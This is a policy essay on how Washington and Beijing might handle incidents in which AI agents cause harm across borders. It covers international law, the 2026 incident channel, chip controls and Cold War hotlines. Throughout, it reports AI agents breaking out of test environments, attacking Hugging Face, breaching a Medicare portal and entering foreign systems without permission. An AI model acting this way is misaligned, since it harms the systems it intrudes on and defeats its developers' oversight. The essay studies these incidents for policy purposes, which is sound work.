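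The warships make every choice harder because Beijing might think the hospital failure is the start of an attack timed to the exercise, and put its forces on alert. Washington would see the alert by satellite but probably not understand the reason for it, because very few people there would know about a broken server in Xiamen. Ordering the ships to stay away from the coast for two days would do the United States little harm and would make Beijing less likely to suspect an attack.

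The timetable is also optimistic, because it requires Beijing to ask quickly and a cloud company to identify its customer within a day. OpenAI needed nine days to connect itself with the main break-in at Hugging Face, even though the attack had been public for four of them, and about eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. At that speed, the laboratory would still know nothing when both governments had to make their most dangerous decisions.

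If a Chinese laboratory's agent disabled hospitals in Los Angeles, American officials would suspect the Chinese government, much as Chinese officials would suspect the American government in the Xiamen case. American officials would point out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and Chinese officials could point to the Pentagon's contracts with American laboratories.

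### When is a state responsible?

International law generally holds a state responsible for what its own agencies do but not for what private companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in articles published in 2001. Courts and governments accept most of the relevant articles as binding custom, though they are not a treaty. An AI agent is not a person in law, so whether a state is responsible for an attack depends on who was running the agent.

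A private company's conduct counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but lacked effective control over the operations in which they committed abuses, so the court did not hold it responsible for all those abuses. By the same reasoning, a Pentagon contract with OpenAI would not make every experiment the company runs an act of the United States.

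A state can also become responsible for an act later by adopting it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. It held that the occupation became Iran's act after the country's leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. A government that praised an AI agent's unordered attack and let it continue might become responsible in the same way.

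| Who runs the agent | Is the attack the state's act? | Does it matter that the agent exceeded its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| A private laboratory testing its own model | No, unless the state directed the attack or later adopted it | Not much, since the state gave no instructions |
| A contractor running a cyber operation for the military | Yes, if the attack was part of the operation | Possibly: the state may not be responsible if the attack clearly went beyond the task, but it is if it controlled the operation |
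| A military or intelligence agency | Yes | No: a state answers for its agencies even when they disobey orders |

Contractors are the hardest case. If the military tells a company to map a foreign port's network and the company's AI agent shuts down the port, lawyers could argue for years about whether the shutdown was incidental to the job. If national law has given the company official powers, the state is responsible for it in the same way as for a government agency. An adversary could not tell which arrangement applied.

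Even if the attack counts as the state's act, the state is legally responsible only if the attack also broke an international obligation. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers only coercion, and an accident isn't an attempt to coerce anyone. Many governments, including France's, say that a harmful cyber operation can violate the victim's sovereignty, but Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such operations. France might therefore consider an accident caused by a British agency unlawful while Britain considers it lawful.

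The victim state also takes a legal risk if it responds. A state wronged by another may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal, to make the responsible state comply with the law. If it targets the wrong state, its countermeasures are unlawful. In the hospital example, China would break the law if it took countermeasures against the United States for a private laboratory's mistake, unless the United States had breached an obligation of its own.

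Washington might have done so through a duty of care, which lawyers call *due diligence*. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed 44 British sailors. The court found that, whoever had laid the mines, Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. It said that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

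Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say it does. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have questioned whether a binding rule exists yet, and the United States has not endorsed one. The UN's 2015 norms include similar wording but are voluntary.

Where the duty applies, a state that knows of serious harm coming from its territory must take reasonable steps to stop it. On the usual view, it doesn't have to monitor every company in advance. The duty would have done little in the Hugging Face case, because the main attack was over before OpenAI had linked it to itself. It would matter more in Xiamen, because once Beijing had reported the servers in Virginia, Washington could no longer claim ignorance and would have to get the cloud company to stop the traffic. Beijing's request at hour 4 is therefore useful even if Beijing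 suspects that the American government is behind the attack.

### The case for dealing with this at home

This diplomacy may be unnecessary if the incidents are ordinary security failures, as the Hugging Face case suggests. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, a team there saw agents using a message board. The people who handled a related problem on 5 July didn't understand its importance, and the tests resumed. Better monitoring, which OpenAI could have introduced without a treaty, might well have prevented the attack.

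Developers would have a reason to contain their agents better if they had to pay for the damage those agents caused. Governments can also impose such rules without waiting for a rival to act. Australian ministers are considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent AI systems from causing such harm. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare breach broke no current law, and that police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants to rule out the defence that someone "did not know the computer was loaded".

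This is probably the best way to prevent most accidents, but it leaves some gaps between rival countries. A Chinese hospital would have little hope of winning a quick judgment against an American laboratory, and American penalties can't make a Chinese laboratory more careful. Harsh penalties could also discourage companies from reporting accidents, so the Australian review recommended some protection for those that report promptly.

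Containment also works best while a few large companies run the most capable agents. As open-weight models catch up, the next runaway agent might belong to a small firm with poor records and no money to pay damages, or to somebody neither government can find. Even with domestic rules in place, a president can't know in the first hours whether a foreign agent acted by mistake. Those rules could shorten the wait by requiring companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and to have someone on duty at all hours who can stop their agents.

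## Have these risks changed what governments do?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. The attack may have prompted the agreement, but the two governments may also have wanted it already, or for reasons unrelated to safety. The evidence that danger leads governments to regulate is stronger when officials change their position after an alarming event, give that event as their reason, and make rules that address the danger.

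### Two governments that took turns losing interest

The first high-level talks between the United States and China on the dangers of AI took place in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency hotline for AI. The best models at the time could barely complete beginner hacking exercises, so the idea predates the abilities that now make it look urgent.

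American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans had high hopes, but people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls. The United States had required licences for sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Beijing saw this as an attempt to hold it back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that China naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He had given China some reason to do so in a September 2022 speech, when he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

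In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, then advised Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found them much more laissez-faire and not particularly interested.

Xi raised the subject again when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, listing AI among possible areas for cooperation, alongside telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found it unclear how the White House had responded. By the end of 2025, China was willing to talk about AI, at least in general terms, but the US apparently was not. If Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed this the following spring, the change should show mainly in Washington.

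### What Mythos changed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking skills. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led the US and Chinese governments to quietly explore an emergency channel. One senior official said the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to start a conversation, though nobody had decided how formal the channel would be. Sullivan, whose own advice had been ignored, said the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

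This is the best evidence that an AI risk changed a government's policy. The officials gave their reason at the time, before they knew whether the talks would succeed, and the administration had ignored the subject for more than a year.

There are still reasons to doubt that these risks changed what governments do. Trump and Xi had agreed in October 2025 to exchange visits, so the Beijing summit needed an agenda anyway, and Xi had already suggested AI. Any change may also have been limited. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said in the same week that US policymakers barely supported formal talks on AI governance because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

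Mythos might also have encouraged talks by showing which country was ahead, without making anyone more afraid of accidents. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up. A government that thinks it is losing a race has a good reason to discuss limits on it. On the American side, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve the talks.

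The leaders did not agree on the channel until September, four months after the Beijing summit. By then the attack on Hugging Face had taken place, and several American companies had disclosed break-ins by their own agents. The delay makes it difficult to attribute the agreement to Mythos alone. The attack and break-ins may have contributed, because they resembled the emergencies the channel was meant for. But officials made their statements about Mythos before these incidents, and nobody involved seems to have explained publicly why the agreement came when it did.

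### Trade officials take over

The officials who negotiated the channel were mainly responsible for trade. The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's term during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The same round dealt with tariff cuts, a trade council and an extension of the trade truce. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. By 21 September, two days before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent had told CNBC that both sides had agreed to open an incident line, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

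Trump and Xi then confirmed the channel and the dialogue at their summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Both governments announced that the dialogue would meet again by November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gives the date as 27 November and says the preparations were again part of the trade consultations. It is doubtful whether this round took place. Beijing publicised the September round soon after it ended, but by 4 December neither government appears to have reported a November meeting. They may have met quietly or postponed the round. They had at least one reason to postpone, since Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20%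 tariff on Chinese goods.

Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen, so Washington could count the 19 November summit as the promised exchange. But five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* in the Chinese magazine Caixin, and the caption above his article still described the next dialogue as due in November. He proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would move them from warning each other about accidents to preventing some.

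### The guardrails of Shenzhen

Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not yet defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he said at the White House that they would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account promised closer cooperation on AI. Apart from Bessent's spoken description of the understanding on military decisions, the public record contains no rule that either leader accepted in Shenzhen.

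On the same trip, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch.

These statements can be reconciled, because a deal between two leaders isn't global regulation, and the two governments could warn each other of accidents without slowing anybody down. Trump had recently told CBS that he didn't oppose guardrails but didn't want them to put the United States second to China, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* (2026). That condition leaves room for a warning line or shared testing methods, but very little for a limit on training, which would restrain the leading country most.

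Bessent was more careful, saying on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and he made no commitment to limit the technology.

### What China wants and what it objects to

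Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short in September, so China and the United States planned to take up specific issues in November. The account published this in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), where it also made its own suggestions for the November dialogue. It suggested that the two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and on which AI incidents each must report and how quickly. It also wanted China to take a full part in discussions of AI and more countries to have a say.

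These suggestions differ sharply from the position of the Chinese delegates in Geneva, who reportedly dismissed runaway AI as a theoretical problem. The account was giving its own view, so the suggestions don't show that China's negotiators have changed their minds. But an account with links to the state is unlikely to publish ideas that Beijing strongly opposes, and these ideas would require Chinese companies and officials to disclose their own failures.

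On 13 November, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on technology and AI and objected to countries stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). His objection is mainly to chip controls. If AI is dangerous enough to need joint rules, Beijing can fairly ask why the United States alone should decide how much computing power China may buy.

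American officials believe that advanced chips strengthen China's army, and they also have past negotiations in mind. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and wins concessions. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, both of which Washington later thought had favored China. American suspicion is reasonable given China's conduct after the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, as is Chinese suspicion given Sullivan's 2022 speech.

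China's commerce ministry also accuses Washington of double standards. American agencies have warned companies that they could lose assets in China under some new Chinese regulations if they comply with American sanctions or export controls. The ministry replied that the United States has imposed such controls for years, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

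China also has export controls. In December 2024 it banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Many observers saw this as retaliation for new American chip restrictions. China later suspended the ban, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the separate ban on exports to American military users remains. Each country therefore already restricts exports because of how the other's armed forces might use them.

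### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released what Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes as the Trump administration's most significant attempt so far to regulate AI exports. Earlier controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but let them rent time on the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

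Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines the speed of a chip with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

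A company could do useful research with that many chips but could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Officials suspect that chips reach China through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so the rule also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exemption for American companies.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council developed the rule that the Commerce Department issued. Treasury Secretary Bessent's department was therefore working on a way to deny China computing power while he prepared to discuss AI safety with China. The two policies are compatible, and Washington likewise controlled exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating with it during the Cold War. But a Chinese official could understandably think that the talks and the controls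 have the same purpose.

China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Xi promised closer cooperation on AI. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, and cites American reports that Trump had put off even tougher limits. Trump told reporters he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

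In 2024 a dispute about chips took over the Geneva talks. In November 2026 a new chip rule did not stop the two leaders from promising to cooperate, which suggests that one or both had come to value good relations more. It isn't clear that AI was the reason. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*) that China needs to keep the controls from escalating and sees Trump as its best chance. If she is right, promising to cooperate on AI safety may be partly a way to get more chips.

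### Rules at home

Concern about cyberattacks should show first in domestic law, which needs no rival's consent.

| Law | Timing | Cyber or infrastructure risk | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, with powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents, including disruption of critical infrastructure | Exempt if a system serves only military, defence or national-security purposes |
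| California's Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | Covers very damaging cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Leaves out lawful activity by the federal government |
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Sets duties for operators of critical infrastructure and calls for monitoring and assessment of AI risks | Leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces |

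All three laws address cyber risk, and lawmakers passed them before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's in December 2025. Mythos cannot have caused these laws, but they are decent evidence that legislators anticipated the danger.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU had set that date in 2024, so the powers were not a response to the intrusion Hugging Face announced two weeks before they took effect.

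Three very different political systems exempt military AI in similar ways. Under the EU Act, a developer that sells a general-purpose model still has duties if an army is among its customers, but a targeting system built only for that army falls outside the Act. Governments usually argue that defence needs separate rules and secrecy, and EU members never gave the EU authority over their national security. Because of these exemptions, none of the laws applies to the drones or targeting software most likely to start a crisis between states.

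According to World Journal, the US government suspended foreign citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models in June 2026 and restored it a few weeks later. The suspension was binding, and it came after the Mythos models had alarmed officials, so it could have been a response to their risks. But a rule based on nationality would have left an American free to misuse the models while shutting out a British engineer who might have used them to repair a hospital's software. The rule fits a wish to stay ahead of other countries at least as well as a wish to prevent attacks, and may have served both.

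The second was the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported. The summer's break-ins by AI agents probably contributed to the accord. It is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. It may also weaken the case for stricter law. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the accord lets his administration say that companies are already dealing with the problem.

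Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow, and that California could go first in building trust and institutions.

### Other reasons for the same decisions

Trade bargaining explains much about the talks. Trade officials run them, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so both sides have a reason to appear friendly until then. But trade bargaining doesn't explain very well why they chose to discuss AI. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was a fairly easy subject for showing results and AI a contentious one. Leaders who merely wanted something to announce could have announced more soybean trade. The Biden administration also held its AI talks without a trade deal to protect. If the truce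 lapsed and the AI talks continued, trade bargaining would look much less important.

Industry lobbying explains why rules are weak better than it explains why they exist. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Much of the industry opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Its weaker successor, Senate Bill 53, instead requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors. Companies don't all want the same thing, however, and Anthropic supported Senate Bill 53.

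Lobbying did not prevent the November chip rule. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until that month, had argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also favoured sales. Their position lost support after reports that banned Nvidia chips had reached China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that observers expected intense scrutiny from Congress. Domestic politics therefore probably explains the rule's timing better than any new discovery about what AI can do.

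It may also explain why Trump warmed to guardrails between September and November. In the meantime his party had lost heavily in the midterm elections, and voters from both parties had shown they opposed unlimited building of data centres. According to KJZZ, a series of technology outages had also led him to replace the White House cyber director. The elections can't explain the September agreement, which came first. The outages complicate the comparison, because if they moved Trump, fragile infrastructure changed policy by angering voters. But voters angry about outages need not blame AI, and at least one of the large failures that month was an ordinary technical fault.

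The most forceful measures come from the wish to slow a rival. When the United States introduced its chip controls in 2022, it said that China could use advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons. Military risk led directly to regulation here, but the United States imposed the controls on China, and they made China less willing to negotiate two years later.

The strongest evidence that these risks affected cooperation between the rivals comes from spring 2026, when Mythos apparently made a previously uninterested administration willing to discuss an emergency channel. Cyber risk probably contributed to the September agreement too, but so did the trade negotiations, and the public evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. The Shenzhen guardrails can't be attributed to any cause because nobody has said what they are. Trump and Xi expect to meet again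 in Miami on 14 and 15 December, four weeks before the truce runs out.

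## What would an incident channel need in order to work?

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for AI. Each government announced it in a single sentence that did not define an incident, and neither has told the public who will answer.

### The two official texts

The White House published the American text late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own the next day. The table uses the reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

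| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| The next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The American text adds that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies", but doesn't list them. China's foreign ministry would only say that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This could matter if a cheap open-weight model shut down a port. Beijing might expect a warning about any AI, while an American lawyer might argue that "super intelligence" meant only the most capable systems. The Trump administration uses the term for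 AI in general, so this dispute is unlikely for now, and a one-sentence definition would prevent it.

American descriptions of the channel's purpose have varied. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. In November Bessent described the channel as a way to give prompt notice of a serious incident involving a government's own models. The first would cover an attack by a criminal gang using somebody else's model, but the second might not. The second is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because Beijing can't see what a stranger in Brazil does with a copy of DeepSeek.

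As late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides must report or what either should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had pointed out in September that the content of the messages was also unclear. Both public accounts of the Shenzhen summit record only an agreement to establish the channel, and neither government appears to have announced that it is in operation.

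The armed forces may get a separate line. CBS News reported that, according to China's foreign ministry, the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Officials would then need to know which line to use if, for example, an American naval drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship.

### From a company's alarm to a reply

A warning has to pass through several hands before it reaches the other government.

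| Step | How it can fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the incident | It isn't watching the agent, or mistakes a break-in for normal activity | Logs that agents can't alter, and staff on duty at all hours |
| It tells its own government | The law doesn't require a report, or allows weeks for one | A deadline in hours, and some protection for companies that report promptly |
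| Technical staff assess the report | Nobody suitable is on duty, or the company withholds its logs | A permanent team with a legal right to see the logs |
| They decide whether it meets the threshold | Officials argue over definitions, or stay silent to avoid embarrassment | Written examples, and authority to send a warning without a minister's approval |
| They send a message | It reaches an unattended mailbox, or the receiver suspects a forgery | Named recipients, encryption and frequent test messages |
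| The receiver checks it and replies | The message contains nothing to check, or the duty officer may not answer without orders | Verifiable details, and an agreed time limit for a first reply |

If each of the six steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only about 53% of the time:

0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.53

One weak step matters even more. If companies detect 40% of serious incidents in time and each of the five later steps works 95% of the time, about 31% of incidents lead to a useful exchange. Perfecting those five steps would raise this to only 40%, but doubling detection to 80% would raise it to 62%. Diplomats can negotiate the last two steps, but detection is probably the weakest, given that OpenAI took about eight weeks to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

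Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing laws provide only part of this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. These might include the Hugging Face attack but probably not the Medicare breach. Reports also go to the state, which doesn't run the channel.

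The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is faster, with an initial report due within two days for the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure. In China, operators of critical infrastructure have had only one hour to report a serious cyber incident since November 2025. But that duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident, so the Chinese government might not hear about a Chinese company's AI agent inside the systems of a hospital in Los Angeles.

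The victim's government will therefore often know about an incident before the government of the company that caused it. A channel that carried only warnings about the sender's own models, as Bessent described, would go unused in that case. The channel also needs to carry questions, such as whether an American company controls a particular server, and each side has to promise to look into them.

### Which incidents deserve a warning?

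Experts disagree about what would trigger a message. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce far fewer messages, but many would come too late to prevent the damage.

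The table compares four possible thresholds. In the hypothetical grid outage, a Chinese company's AI that manages large batteries for an American power company misreads a sensor and disconnects all the batteries, and a city loses power for three hours.

| Incident | Physical harm | Critical infrastructure affected | Unauthorised access to a foreign system | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
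| Hugging Face | No | Probably not | No, since both companies are American | Yes |
| Medicare | No | Unclear: a health agency, but only its statistics portal | Yes | Yes |
| Grid outage | Yes, if the blackout hurts people or equipment | Yes | No: the power company had let the AI in | Perhaps not: staff could still switch it off |

No single threshold works for all three cases. A threshold based on unauthorised foreign access would cover the Medicare breach, which did little damage, but miss a blackout. One based on loss of control would cover the Hugging Face incident, but it is the hardest to define. Read literally, it would also have required the United States to warn Germany about the 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents wrote on a German wiki.

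A low threshold could also bury the important messages. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year, and one in a million ends inside a foreign system without permission. A rule based on access would produce 1,000 warnings a year, or nearly three a day. If 1% of those involve critical infrastructure, a rule based on the type of target would produce 10. If one of those 10 does physical harm, a rule based on harm would produce one. An officer who reads three trivial warnings a day will probably be too slow to read the serious one. With only one message a year, though, the officer may forget the procedure.

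Two levels would work better than a single threshold. A government would send an urgent message when an AI system has disrupted critical infrastructure in the other country or may do so within hours, or when an agent is still active in the other country's systems and its developer can't stop it. Everything else would go on a list that technical staff exchange once a month. The grid outage would be urgent. The Hugging Face attack would also have been urgent while it was going on, if the victim had been Chinese. The Medicare breach would go on the monthly list, unless it happened during a military crisis, when even a small intrusion can look like preparation for war.

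Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government won't announce its own attack, but it could warn its rival about an attack by criminals. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, sees misuse by non-state actors as perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation, and proposes confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. That seems right, because neither government has to admit a mistake when it reports a criminal attack. Bessent has mentioned similar subjects for the dialogue, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

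Agreeing on a list of reportable incidents could still be difficult in Washington. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He might see that drift in a deal with Beijing that requires American companies to report incidents. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role.

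### What the first message should contain

The first message has to be sent quickly, so it will be incomplete. A useful one might read: "At 14:10 GMT an AI agent run by an American company entered a server at this address in Xiamen. The company stopped it at 15:05. We do not yet know what it changed. We know of no government involvement and are still checking. A technician is available on this number, and we will write again at 18:00."

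Chinese technicians could compare the address and both times with the server's records within minutes. A match would make the message more credible, though a state that had planned the attack would know the same details. The promised update gives Beijing a reason to wait until 18:00 before deciding anything. Washington also claims no more in the message than it knows.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. An agreement could address the second gap by requiring the receiver to acknowledge an urgent message within 30 minutes, preserve its logs and name a technical contact. It shouldn't require the receiver to accept the sender's explanation or hold back from defending itself, because no government would keep such a promise if it believed it was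 under attack.

### Why governments used some crisis lines and ignored others

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offering terms took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It was a teleprinter, not the red telephone of popular legend. Each side wrote in its own language, so interpreters did not have to translate a leader's words on the spot. Operators tested the line around the clock.

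The Washington-Moscow hotline helped during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were heading for the area only to investigate. Soviet forces nearby might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. The message worked partly because those forces could watch where the aircraft went. Both leaders also badly wanted to stay out of the fighting and had the authority to act on what they read.

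In 1971 the two governments added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The hotline agreement had set up the equipment but hadn't required either government to use it in any particular case. The 2026 announcements are at the same early stage, except that the public doesn't know whether any equipment exists.

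In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their manoeuvres and to exchange information about collisions. Officers met nearly every year to review complaints, and dangerous encounters became less common. The agreement lasted because both navies had the same problem and could settle complaints without involving their foreign ministries. It also set rules, so an officer could complain about a specific act. No such rules exist yet for an AI incident channel, and a break-in by an AI agent is much harder to detect than a ship on a collision course.

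In June 2013 Obama and Putin extended crisis communication to cyber incidents. They linked the two countries' computer emergency teams, let officials send cyber warnings through the centres that already exchanged nuclear notifications around the clock, and set up a telephone line between senior security advisers. Using existing centres was sensible because their staff already knew how to send and receive urgent messages. But Washington suspended the related cyber talks after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but a working channel can't make a government confirm an accusation against itself, and Russia kept denying that it had interfered.

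The American record with China is more discouraging. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and for hours the American ambassador couldn't get Chinese officials to return his calls. The two countries set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused a call from the American defence secretary. Its defence ministry said the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere.

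China's silence has several likely causes. Chinese officers often can't say anything substantive until the party leadership has decided on a position, which takes time in a crisis. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. And some Chinese strategists think a reliable line makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, which Beijing wants them to stop doing.

China does answer when it sees a benefit. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart to reassure China after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Staff had arranged the calls in advance. China may answer an AI channel more reliably than the military lines for the same reason, since it could lose a hospital or a power station if it left a warning about a runaway agent unanswered.

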